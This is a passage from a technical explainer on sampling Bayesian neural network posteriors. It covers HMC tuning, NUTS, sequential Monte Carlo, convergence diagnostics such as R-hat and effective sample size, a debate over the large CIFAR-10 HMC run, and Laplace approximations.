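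To see why, consider the joint density of weights and momentum, which is proportional to exp(−H). It is the posterior times an independent standard normal for the momentum, so redrawing the momentum leaves it unchanged. Now take a small region A of weights and momenta, and let B be the region where the leapfrog steps take it once the final momentum is reversed. Each leapfrog update shifts either p or w by an amount that depends only on the other, so B has the same volume as A. Leapfrog is also reversible, so the same procedure started in B leads back to A. The probability of being in A and moving to B is therefore proportional to

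exp(−H_A) · min(1, exp(H_A − H_B)) = min(exp(−H_A), exp(−H_B))

Swapping A and B does not change the right-hand side, so equal probability flows in each direction and the joint density stays the same. This argument does not cover how long a chain takes to reach the posterior from a poor starting point, which depends on the settings.

### Trajectory length and step size

The trajectory length is the number of steps times the step size. A trajectory that is too short leaves successive samples close together, so the chain behaves like a random walk. If it is too long, the particle turns back toward its starting point and the extra gradient evaluations are wasted.

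A Gaussian shows what length to aim for. On a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the particle swings back and forth with period 2πσ. After a quarter of a period its position is σ times its initial momentum, which has nothing to do with where it started, so the new sample is independent of the old one. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues turn this into a rule for networks:

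trajectory length = π · (prior standard deviation) / 2

They base the rule on the prior's width, arguing that the prior largely sets the scale of the posterior in a large network. In their samples, most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's. Longer trajectories improved accuracy and likelihood in their tests, even at tens of thousands of gradients per sample.

For the two-weight network, the rule gives a trajectory length of 1.57, or about 16 steps of 0.1. But near a peak, the posterior is narrowest in the direction that changes the slope, with a width of 0.24. Small oscillations in that direction have a period of 1.48, so a trajectory of length 1.57 ends almost where it began along that direction. Neal found the same problem in his 100-variable Gaussian, where trajectories of 150 steps of 0.013 took variables with standard deviations near 0.31 through a full cycle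 and those near 0.62 through half a cycle. Neither group changed much in magnitude from sample to sample. He fixes this by randomly varying the step size or the number of steps from one trajectory to the next.

On a Gaussian, leapfrog is stable only if the step size is less than twice the standard deviation in the narrowest direction. Above that limit, the energy error grows exponentially with the number of steps and HMC rejects nearly every proposal. At the peaks of the two-weight posterior, the limit is 0.47.

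The ceiling can differ between regions, which is harder to notice. On the ridge at (2, 0.45), the two-weight posterior is narrower and the ceiling drops to 0.31. A step of 0.4 would therefore look fine in a trial run near a peak but fail further out, and about 9% of the posterior has a weight beyond 2 in magnitude. Neal warns that a chain with such a step may never visit the region where it fails. If the chain did enter, it would reject almost every attempt to leave and stay for a very long time. Such long stays must be very rare if the chain has the correct stationary distribution. Drawing the step size at random helps here as well, because some trajectories then use a small enough step.

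In large networks the step has to be smaller still, because the energy error adds up over all the weights. Izmailov and colleagues ran 50 iterations at each of four step sizes on an image classifier. They left out the accept-reject step and recorded the acceptance probability it would have used:

| Step size | Average acceptance probability | Log-likelihood of the averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
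| 0.00001 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
| 0.0001 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

The acceptance rate halves between the second and third rows while the predictive scores stay the same, so those scores are a poor guide to whether the step is small enough. At a fixed trajectory length, cutting the step size tenfold requires ten times as many gradient evaluations per sample.

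Giving the weights different masses can ease the conflict. If each weight's mass, which is the variance of its momentum, equals the inverse of its posterior variance, all weights oscillate at similar rates, and those with narrow posteriors no longer force tiny steps on those with wide ones. This requires estimating each weight's scale in advance, and Neal cautions that it is unclear which scales to use when weights are correlated.

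### Burn-in and number of chains

Early samples reflect the starting point, so practitioners discard them as burn-in. Izmailov and colleagues chose the length of the burn-in by checking how discarding more early samples changed the predictions of the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, performance rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations. On the IMDB film reviews, which are classified as positive or negative, they saw no trend and judged that 10 iterations would be enough. Their algorithm omits the accept-reject step during burn-in so that rejections can't hold the chain at a poor starting point.

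This check covers only predictions, and only the regions the chain has reached. A chain that has settled into one part of the posterior can look steady even if it has missed others. Running several chains from different random starts and comparing them with convergence diagnostics gives some protection.

In the two-weight network, the easiest path between the two peaks passes through the origin, where U is 4.05 higher than at the peaks. A particle at a peak can cross only if its kinetic energy exceeds 4.05, which happens in about 1 in 57 momentum draws, and if it is also moving in the right direction. Failing to cross is harmless here because both peaks give the same function. If they gave different functions and each chain stayed at one peak, pooling the chains would weight each peak by the number of chains that started near it, not by its probability. Neal says that combining such runs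 is not valid.

Izmailov and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, running two or three chains was only slightly better than running one. They take this as evidence that barriers in the posterior do not obstruct HMC much.

### Changes to the network

Some standard components of deep learning, such as ReLU, work poorly with HMC. Leapfrog relies on the gradient changing smoothly along the path, but ReLU has a kink at zero, so the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. Because the jump doesn't shrink with the step size ε, a step that crosses a kink puts an error of order ε into the momentum, whereas leapfrog's usual error per step is of order ε³. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024) derive this rate in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*, and their experiments confirm that the larger error leads to more rejected proposals. Izmailov and colleagues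 replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape, which raised acceptance without hurting overall performance.

Batch normalisation rescales a unit's activations using the other examples in the batch, so the output for one image depends on the others, and the likelihood is no longer a product of one factor per example. Izmailov and colleagues instead used filter response normalisation, which works on each input separately.

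They also left out data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips training images. With augmentation, U and its gradient are random, so two evaluations at the same weights differ and the energy change in the accept-reject step is no longer meaningful. Averaging over the random changes would restore a fixed function, but that function can't be cleanly interpreted as a likelihood. Estimating gradients from small batches of data causes a similar problem, so a reference run uses the full dataset at every step.

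### Automatic tuning for small networks

Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, remove the need to choose the number of steps. Their sampler, known as NUTS, monitors whether the particle is still moving away from its start. Half the squared distance from the start changes at the rate

(w − w_start) · p

and when this turns negative, the particle is on its way back. Simply stopping there would break reversibility, because a trajectory run backwards from the stopping point need not stop at the original start. NUTS therefore extends the path forwards or backwards in time, choosing the direction at random, first by one step, then by two, four and so on. It stops when the two ends of the path, or of certain sections within it, begin to approach each other.

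The sampler then picks the next weights from the points along the path. Before building the path, it draws a threshold uniformly between zero and the value of exp(−H) at the starting point, and only points where exp(−H) exceeds this threshold are eligible. To preserve the balance of flows, it also excludes points from which it could not have built the same path. This selection replaces the final accept-reject step.

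Dual averaging sets the step size during warm-up, lowering it when the acceptance rate is below a target and raising it when the rate is above. According to *Understanding the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo through its Physics Fundamentals and Examples* (2025), the best settings may differ between regions of the posterior. NUTS adapts the path length to the region at every iteration, but it uses the same step size everywhere after warm-up, which can still be too large for a narrow ridge.

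For networks with up to a few thousand weights, NUTS is the natural way to build a reference. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) ran it on a housing dataset with networks of 752 and 5,852 weights, using four chains with 1,000 warm-up and 1,000 retained draws each. They started each chain from a different trained solution. These solutions all underestimated the noise in the data, but on both networks the chains moved away from them and agreed on a higher noise level. The researchers checked whether the chains agreed on the noise level and the test error, but not on the individual weights.

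Run time rises quickly with depth. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted 500 noisy points from a one-dimensional curve, using 20 units per layer. Going from one hidden layer to six raised the number of weights from 61 to 2,161 and increased the run time more than 15-fold with ReLU units and more than 30-fold with sigmoid units. With two or more hidden layers, the smooth sigmoid networks took about twice as long as the ReLU ones, the reverse of what the analysis of kinks might suggest. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that a difference in step sizes is the reason. Run time alone does not show which activation is more efficient, because it does not measure how much independent information the draws contain.

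### The CIFAR-10 run

Izmailov and colleagues built their main reference for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They used 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural network computation. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that each TPU held exactly 80. Each TPU also held a copy of the current weights, and the TPUs combined their gradients at every leapfrog step.

The prior variance was 1/5, so the rule above gives a trajectory length of 0.702. At a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 gradient evaluations over the whole training set. Earlier full-batch HMC on networks generally used no more than 100 leapfrog steps. NUTS would need 17 doublings for a path this long, and common software stops after ten by default.

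Each sample took roughly an hour. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each as burn-in and kept the next 240, or 720 in total. Including burn-in, the run used over 60 million passes through the training data. Their ordinary training runs used 500 passes, so the same computation could have trained the network about 120,000 times. They present the run as a research tool and call HMC impractical for most realistic uses.

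They also built smaller references. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they kept 120 samples. For the film reviews, they kept 1,200 samples and used a prior variance of 1/40, which shortened the trajectory to 24,836 steps and the time per sample to 105 seconds. They chose the prior variances by accuracy on validation data. Each set of samples therefore represents the posterior under one tuned prior, and an approximation can be compared fairly with it only if both use the same prior, likelihood and training data.

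No full-batch run since then appears to be larger. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) calls that earlier run the largest HMC experiment ever done on a Bayesian neural network. A standard ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights. *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025) reports 50,000 iterations on a network of 40,701 weights, but with only 400 data points and a sampler that takes a single leapfrog step per proposal. Full-batch work in 2026 has reached about 97,000 weights, using a different kind of sampler and a few hours on one graphics processor.

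### Other routes to a reference

That sampler was sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of weight settings, called particles, from the prior to the posterior in stages. In the usual version, each stage has a target distribution proportional to the prior times a power of the likelihood, and the power grows from zero to one over the stages. At each stage the algorithm gives the particles importance weights to match the new distribution, replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones, and moves each particle with a few Markov chain steps. Multiplying the average importance weights from all the stages gives an estimate of the evidence, which HMC does not provide.

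This can fail badly when a small region contains most of the probability. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, tested it on a mixture in which a narrow spike contains 90% of the probability and a broad Gaussian the rest. The particles missed the spike, and the log evidence came out about 2.3 too low, which is what losing 90% of the total would produce. Yallup's alternative follows nested sampling but softens its floor on the likelihood. With a hard floor, the gradient inside the allowed region comes only from the prior and gives no information about the likelihood. In the soft version, with E(w) for the negative log-likelihood and c for the current ceiling on it, the target is

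prior(w) · (c − E(w))²

wherever E(w) is below c, and zero elsewhere. Its gradient points towards better fits, so gradient-based moves work again, and the method recovered the correct evidence for the spike.

On five classification datasets, with networks of 528 to 1,280 weights, Yallup's method, ordinary sequential Monte Carlo and NUTS gave nearly identical predictions. The two sequential methods' log evidence ratios between tanh and ReLU networks agreed to within 0.6. Agreement between such different samplers supports a reference better than a good score from any one of them. NUTS produced roughly three to five times as many effective samples per gradient, although the two kinds of sampler measure effective samples differently. Yallup looked for a spike-like concentration in the network posteriors and found no sign of one.

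Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, ran the larger experiment, on image classifiers with 61,706 and 96,658 weights. They move each particle with three leapfrog steps and, instead of accepting or rejecting the move, multiply the particle's importance weight by exp(−ΔH). On handwritten digits, full-batch gradients gave 98.0% accuracy in about three hours. Using batches of 500 images for the first 90% of the iterations, then the full dataset, gave 97.8% in 26 minutes. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) also combines sequential Monte Carlo with small batches, on the grounds that full-batch gradients are often infeasible. The runs by Millard and colleagues are doubtful references even with full batches, because each particle moves for only 1.2 units of simulated time over 200 iterations with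 steps of 0.002, and gets a new random momentum every 0.006 units.

Piecewise-deterministic samplers avoid finite steps. In the ZigZag sampler, every weight increases or decreases at constant speed and reverses direction at random times. A weight w_i with velocity v_i, equal to 1 or −1, reverses at the rate max(0, v_i · ∂U/∂w_i), so it reverses only while its motion is increasing U. At (0.9, 0.9) in the two-weight network, an increasing weight is moving towards the posterior peak and has a reversal rate of zero, while a decreasing weight has a rate of 0.81. The path spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, with no discretisation error and no rejected proposals.

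Drawing the reversal times is difficult because it requires an upper bound on the rate over the next stretch of the path. Arnstad and colleagues estimate the bound from the rate and its slope at both ends of the stretch, which can fail if the rate curves one way and then the other in between. Their program detected no failures on the regression datasets, but it checks only at the times it proposes for a reversal. The method can sample a kind of posterior that HMC cannot. If the prior gives each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero, the density has no usable gradient there for HMC to follow, but a "sticky" ZigZag can hold a weight at zero for a random time before releasing it. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, there is little reason to use the sampler yet. For the noise level, NUTS produced about 20 times as many effective samples per gradient on the network with 752 weights,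 and about 50 times as many on the one with 5,852.

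## Checking whether the reference samples can be trusted

HMC and NUTS draw from the posterior if they run for long enough, but nobody can prove that a given run on a large network was long enough. Researchers therefore look for signs that it was too short, usually by comparing chains. For some networks they can also compare the samples with an answer computed without the sampler, which is stronger evidence.

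### R-hat and effective sample size

R-hat is the most widely used comparison between chains. It applies to one quantity at a time, such as a single weight or the predicted probability of one class for one image. Suppose M chains each record N values of the quantity. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let V be the variance of the M chain averages. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the standard definition:

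R-hat = √( (W·(N − 1)/N + V) / W ) ≈ √(1 + V/W)

If all the chains cover the same distribution, their averages are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. If each chain stays in its own region, V is large and so is R-hat. Current practice is to cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that R-hat is also high when a chain's average drifts.

Chains can agree and still contain too little information for a precise average. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would estimate the average equally well. For S draws whose correlation at a separation of t draws is ρ_t,

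ESS = S / (1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + …))

If the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring draws, 0.09 at a separation of two, and so on, then 1,000 draws estimate a mean about as precisely as 538 independent ones.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size (ESS) above 400. The limits on R-hat and ESS are closely related. When the chains sample the same distribution, the variance of their means, V, is about M·W/ESS, where M is the number of chains and W is the variance within them. R-hat is then about √(1 + M/ESS). Splitting each of four chains in half gives M = 8, so R-hat is about 1.01 when the ESS is 400. At that ESS, the standard error of the estimated posterior mean is a twentieth of the posterior standard deviation, or 0.017 for the slope of the two-weight network.

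The traditional limit was 1.1, but Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can fall below it well before convergence. For example, the chains may all move towards the centre of the distribution early in a run and spread out again only later. R-hat can also miss chains that have the same average but different spreads. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one with a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat stayed well under 1.1. A network sampler could fail in this way if its step size is too large for the narrow parts of a ridge. Their revised R-hat also compares how far the draws lie from the median, and it uses ranks so that a few extreme values can't hide a difference.

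### Chains stuck at different peaks

Suppose one chain on the two-weight network stays near the positive peak and another stays near the negative one. The mean of w1 is 1.00 in the first chain and −1.00 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.51 in each. The variance of the two means is 2.00, compared with 0.26 within each chain, so R-hat for w1 is 2.95 (2.5 if each chain is cut in half). With 1,000 nearly independent draws per chain, an ESS calculated only from the correlations within chains is about 2,000. An estimate that also includes the difference between chains is far lower. Vehtari and colleagues note that with well-separated peaks it is close to the number of peaks found, which here is two.

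Because the peaks are mirror images, the slope has the same distribution in both chains, with mean 0.84. The slope's R-hat is 1, and the predictions are correct.

The weight-space R-hat is easy to lower without learning anything new. If the sampler flips the signs of both weights with probability one half after each step, R-hat for both weights falls to 1, but the sampled functions are exactly the same as before. The sampler is still valid because the flip leaves the posterior unchanged. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of NUTS and of the CIFAR-10 run, makes the same point about randomly reordering hidden units.

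Peaks that give different functions are more dangerous. Suppose the hidden unit has a ReLU, so that f(x) = w2·max(0, w1·x), and there is a second observation, y = 0.8 at x = −1. The network cannot fit both points because its only hidden unit is active on just one side of zero. If w1 is positive, the network can fit the observation at x = 1 but must predict zero at x = −1, and if w1 is negative, it does the reverse. Computing the evidence separately for each sign of w1 gives the positive side 81% of the posterior probability and the negative side 19%. The mean prediction at x = 1 is 0.84 on the positive side and zero on the negative side, so the exact posterior mean there is 0.81 × 0.84, or 0.68.

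Now suppose every chain stays on the side where it starts. One chain on each side gives a badly wrong pooled mean of 0.42, but the failure is easy to see because R-hat for the prediction is 2.7. Two chains on the positive side give a mean of 0.84, which is also wrong, but R-hat is 1 for every weight and prediction. If the starting signs are random, two chains start on the same side half the time, and four chains all start on the same side one time in eight. More chains help here because random starts reach both sides equally often. They would help much less if most of the probability lay in a region that random starts rarely reach.

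### Diagnostics for the CIFAR-10 run

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for both weights and predictions. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and 98% on the film reviews, had an R-hat below 1.1. R-hat was also low for most weights but very large for some, and the researchers concluded that the chains fail to mix in some directions. Cross-sections of the posterior density supported this conclusion, because a cross-section through samples from one chain looked different from one through samples from several chains.

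They left out the square root when computing R-hat, so their limit of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.05 on the usual scale. This matches the limit in Stan's documentation but is still loose compared with the 1.01 of Vehtari and colleagues. One participant in the Stan discussion had criticised the 1.1 as much looser than both. By the approximation above, a probability whose R-hat is exactly at the limit has an ESS of roughly 30, although the three chains contain 720 samples. The standard error of its average is 18% of the posterior standard deviation, compared with 4% for 720 independent draws. The same participant expected some high R-hat values by chance, given the short chains and the many probabilities, but still read the overall distribution as a sign of non-convergence.

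The many low values in weight space are weak evidence of good mixing. Another participant pointed out that a weight with little effect on the network has a posterior that resembles its prior, so the weight looks the same in every chain, wherever the chain is. This may apply to most weights in the run, since their posterior spread was close to the prior's.

Hoffman interprets the results cautiously. Because hidden units can be reordered, all the weights in a layer should have the same marginal posterior, and a perfectly mixed chain would have an R-hat near 1 for each of them. If reordering were the only obstacle to mixing, R-hat would still have been low for every prediction. It was not low for some, so the chains differ to some extent in the functions they sample. Hoffman was unsure whether anyone, including his own team, had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width network.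 Hron and colleagues have done so with rejection sampling, though only for a small dataset.

Samplers for smaller networks also mix less well in the weights than in the predictions. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023) compares networks with linear models on four datasets and finds much higher weight-space R-hats for the networks, mainly because the posteriors of individual weights have several peaks. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the outputs mixed reasonably well on a regression problem, but the weights mixed less well. Changes that improved the weight-space diagnostics made no appreciable difference to the predictions. *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sampler is not inherently at a disadvantage if it stays in one part of weight space.

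A low R-hat does not prove that the chains have converged, although a high one shows that they have not. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) uses R-hat only for a lower bound on the time a sampler needs to reach equilibrium.

### Bushnaq's objection

Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues in the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the CIFAR-10 chains do not cover the posterior properly. He assumes that predictions averaged over the HMC samples generalise worse than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). He finds this result implausible from the exact posterior, because he regards exact Bayesian updating as the best possible use of the data.

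His explanation draws on singular learning theory. He holds that networks generalise well because exponentially more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones. A correct sampler would therefore spend most of its time in the large regions that produce simple functions. He suspects that the HMC chains jump rapidly between regions and spend too much time in small ones, whose functions generalise poorly. If every chain did this, their predictions would agree and the function-space R-hat would be low. He concludes that chains need to mix in weight space, where the diagnostics were worse. One reply to the post agrees and says the paper made an elementary mistake.

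On the normal CIFAR-10 test set, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy and ordinary SGD training reached 83.4%. On corrupted test images, HMC scored 70.9%, slightly below SGD at 71.0% and well below deep ensembles at 77.0%. But Bayesian averaging is optimal only for data that follow the assumed prior and likelihood. Corrupted images do not follow the distribution of the training data, so even an exact posterior can predict them badly.

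Rapid jumping would also not produce the error Bushnaq describes. At equilibrium, HMC moves equal amounts of probability in both directions between any two regions, so in the ReLU example a chain on the smaller side must be about 4.3 times as likely to cross as a chain on the larger side. A chain that crosses often therefore soon spends the right share of its time on each side.

A more serious possibility is that chains cross between regions too rarely. If a posterior has many small regions and a few large ones that are hard to find, a chain could wander among the small ones for a very long time. Several chains could do this and still agree with each other. Izmailov and colleagues found that two or three chains predict only slightly better than one, which suggests that the regions their chains reached correspond to similar functions. This finding gives no information about regions that none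 of the chains reached.

For prediction, a chain must visit each function in proportion to that function's total probability. It can do so without visiting every symmetric copy of the weights, so it doesn't have to mix over the whole of weight space. Bushnaq is right, however, that agreement in function space does not guarantee the correct proportions.

### Comparison with finite-width theory

We can also check the samples against a theoretical prediction, which does not depend on the chains. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) derive one for nonlinear networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. They start from the infinite-width Gaussian process, whose covariance between two outputs depends only on the architecture and the inputs. In a finite network, that covariance fluctuates with the weights. They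 model the fluctuations with Wishart matrices, which is exact for deep linear networks but approximate for nonlinear ones. For a fully connected network with one output, the posterior then reduces to Gaussian process regression with the covariance rescaled by a single factor that depends on the data.

They compared the theory with samples from networks that had 200 units in each hidden layer, varying the depth and the number of training examples. In one set of runs, the networks distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They set what they call the temperature to 0.1. It divides only the squared-error loss, not the prior term, so the target distribution is the ordinary posterior with noise variance 0.1, as in the two-weight example.

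They used two samplers. Langevin Monte Carlo takes a gradient step and adds random noise:

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2Tη) × standard normal noise

Here L is the loss including the prior term, T is the noise variance and η is the step size. This version has no accept-reject step, so it has a bias proportional to η. They checked in a representative case that a smaller η gave a compatible average. They also ran NUTS, which has no such bias. Each experimental point used chains of roughly ten million network samples.

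For the handwritten digits, R² was 0.993 for the training loss and 0.999 for the test error. This is not the usual R², which compares a prediction with the average of the data. Theirs compares the theory with the infinite-width limit:

R² = 1 − Σ[(theory − samples)/samples]² / Σ[(infinite width − samples)/samples]²

An R² of zero means the theory does no better than the infinite-width limit, and an R² of 0.999 means its typical relative error is about 3% of the limit's. Agreement was somewhat weaker on photographs of cars and planes (0.982 and 0.955) and on random inputs with ReLU networks (0.992 and 0.914).

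This is good evidence that the samplers worked, because a sampling error would go unnoticed only if an unrelated calculation had a matching error. But R² compares only losses averaged over the posterior. Samples could match these averages and still have the wrong distribution over individual weights or over the predictions at a particular input.

### False equilibrium in deeper networks

The agreement broke down in networks that combined many layers with many training examples per unit. Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the cars-and-planes task with 2.5 training examples for each unit in a layer and a noise variance of 0.01. With six or more hidden layers, the training loss and test error suddenly fell well below the theory's predictions.

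The histories of the chains show how this happened. After the initial burn-in, the loss fluctuated around a constant value, as it would at equilibrium. Much later it dropped to a lower value and stayed there. Physicists call such a long-lived false equilibrium metastable. The first plateau lasted up to millions of updates, depending on the sampler. With NUTS, which moves much farther per sample, it lasted a few hundred iterations in a network with eight hidden layers. The researchers never saw a chain return to the higher plateau.

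They repeated the experiment using Langevin sampling with and without an accept-reject step, and using a gradient-free sampler. All gave the same long-run averages as NUTS, so it is unlikely that one sampler's step size or way of moving caused the drop. The drop also grew when they increased width and data together, so it is not specific to very small networks.

A run that ended on the plateau could have passed every check described so far. The loss was steady there, and chains on the same plateau would agree with one another. The averages over the plateau also matched the theory, while those after the drop did not.

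These results give some support to Bushnaq's concern, but not to the mechanism he proposed. The states that took longest to find had lower test error, as expected from his argument. There were also no return jumps, which suggests that these states hold more of the probability. The experiment did not measure the volume of either region.

It is unknown whether the CIFAR-10 posterior has a similar plateau. ResNet-20 has 20 layers, but it also has skip connections and a normalisation method that the plain networks lacked, so the threshold of about five layers does not carry over. Level performance over the 240 samples kept from each HMC chain does not rule out a later drop, because the plateau under NUTS lasted for about as many samples. However, each HMC trajectory took many more steps than under NUTS.

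### Simulation-based calibration

Researchers can test a sampler on data they generate themselves, without any theory of the network. They draw a function from the prior, add noise to its values to make a dataset, and run the sampler on that dataset. Then they find the rank of the true function's value at some input among the sampled values there. They repeat this with many functions and datasets. If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely.

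Drawing a function from the prior and then data from the likelihood gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then a function from the posterior. Once the data are fixed, the true function is therefore another posterior draw. If the true value is ranked among 1,000 independent posterior samples, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks. A 90% posterior interval should also contain the true value 90% of the time. If a sampler's distribution were Gaussian with the right centre but half the right width, its 90% intervals would contain the true value only 59% of the time, and too many ranks would fall at the extremes.

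Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, applied this test to 3,120 generated problems. They took the inputs from 13 real tabular datasets but generated the outputs themselves, using four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training inputs. Three kinds of prior supplied the true functions, with 1,040 problems each:

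| Prior over functions | How they sampled the posterior | Coverage of 90% intervals | Range across 104 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian processes | Exact formula | 0.899 | 0.880–0.932 |
| Sums of 200 regression trees | 250 Markov chains | 0.902 | 0.881–0.921 |
| Networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units | NUTS, 4 chains | 0.901 | 0.838–0.957 |

The rank histograms were flat for all three. The wider range for the networks may be partly chance, because each setting contains only ten problems, and a smooth function that lies outside its interval at one input is likely to lie outside it at many nearby inputs.

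A sampler that ignored the data and drew from the prior would also pass this check, because the true function is a draw from the prior too. Wizgall and colleagues ruled this out by checking that the posterior mean correlated with the true function. The median correlation was between 0.94 and 1.00 for the three kinds of prior.

Network runs were kept only if their function-space R-hat was at most 1.05 at every evaluation point. When the training inputs covered the whole input range, 5.3% of the random seeds failed and were replaced, compared with 8.6% when the inputs left out the outer part of the range. The calibration result therefore applies to runs that had passed the R-hat check.

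The runs were screened on their predictions alone, which makes the result relevant to Bushnaq's claim about weight space. A layer of 50 tanh units has 50! orderings and 2^50 combinations of signs that give the same function, so 1,000 draws can visit only a tiny fraction of these equivalent settings. The runs were still calibrated after this screening, so agreement in function space was a useful check for these networks, which have between 301 and 1,151 weights.

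Hoffman suggests that small networks may be harder to sample than large ones, because the loss surfaces of heavily overparameterised networks are easier to explore. If so, calibration on small networks would be more encouraging for larger ones. The plateaus that Baglioni and colleagues found suggest the opposite, since they grew more pronounced with size when the ratio of data to width was fixed.

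Repeating the test on ResNet-20 would require a new HMC run for every generated dataset, each using about as much compute as the original. Even then, it would only measure calibration on functions drawn from the prior. The labels of real photographs may be very unlike the labels those functions generate, so a sampler that works on typical draws from the prior could still fail on the posterior given the real labels.

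## Fitting a Laplace approximation

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained network and the curvature of the loss at its weights, whereas the CIFAR-10 reference took over 60 million passes through the training data. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the method in the 18th century, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes using it to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian and to estimate the evidence.

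### A Gaussian from the curvature

Write U(w) for the negative log of prior times likelihood, including all constants, and w* for the MAP estimate. A second-order Taylor expansion around w* gives

U(w) ≈ U(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of U at w*. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a peak. Exponentiating −U then gives the shape of a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. The volume under that shape is the Laplace estimate of the evidence. With d weights, it is

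p(D) ≈ p(D | w*) · p(w*) (2π)^(d/2) / √det H

The first factor measures how well the network fits the data at its best. The rest is roughly the share of the prior's probability in the region the posterior occupies, so it penalises networks that need finely tuned weights.

At the peak (0.949, 0.949) of the two-weight network, H has diagonal entries of 10 and off-diagonal entries of 8. Its eigenvalues are 18, for the direction in which both weights grow together and change the slope, and 2, for the direction in which one grows as the other shrinks. The fit factor of 1.20 and the prior share of 0.068 give an evidence of 0.081. This counts only one of the two peaks, so doubling it gives the full estimate of 0.163, compared with an exact value of 0.154.

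The same correction matters more in larger networks. A layer of ten tanh units has about 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings, so counting them all adds 22 to the log evidence, provided they are well separated. Omitting the correction would bias a comparison between networks of different widths.

Inverting H gives each weight a variance of 0.278 and the pair a covariance of −0.222. The approximation has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.53 for each weight, close to the exact values of 1.00 and 0.51 on the positive side.

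### Sampled and linearised predictions

The obvious way to predict, drawing weights from this Gaussian and running the network with each draw, can give a worse central prediction than using the MAP weights alone. For the two-weight network, it gives a slope of 0.68 ± 0.48 (mean and standard deviation), while the exact posterior gives 0.84 ± 0.33. The MAP slope of 0.90 is closer to the exact mean.

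The error arises because the posterior's ridge is curved. The Gaussian is widest in the direction where w1 rises and w2 falls by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The ridge follows that direction near the peak, then bends along a hyperbola. Moving two standard deviations from the peak in a straight line gives the weights (1.95, −0.05), whose slope is −0.10. The Gaussian's density there is 14% of its peak value, but the posterior's is only 0.09% of its own.

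Linearised prediction replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP estimate:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

Here J(x) is the row of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Since f_lin is linear in w, Gaussian weights give a Gaussian output with mean f(x, w*) and variance J H⁻¹ Jᵀ, without any sampling. For the two-weight network, this gives 0.90 ± 0.32. Moving along the Gaussian's long axis leaves the linearised slope at 0.9, just as moving along the hyperbola does in the real network. Using a straight Gaussian for a curved posterior and linearising the network both introduce errors, but these largely cancel. Linearising cannot reproduce the shift in the mean from 0.90 to 0.84, because the linearised network's mean prediction always equals the MAP prediction.

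For classification, the Gaussian describes the network's raw score, which must then pass through a sigmoid or softmax. With two classes, the usual shortcut is to divide the mean score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, before applying the sigmoid. A mean score of 3 gives a probability of 95% if the variance is 0, but 87% if the variance is 4.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, give a more general reason to linearise. It starts from how practitioners compute the Hessian. For squared error with noise variance σ² and one output, the Hessian of U is

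H = Σ JᵀJ/σ² − Σ (residual/σ²) ∇²f + prior precision

where the sums run over the training examples and the prior precision is the inverse of the prior variance. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) drops the middle term, the only one that requires second derivatives of the network. What remains of the likelihood's curvature can't be negative, so with a Gaussian prior the covariance is valid wherever the optimiser stopped. The true Hessian offers no such guarantee away from a peak.

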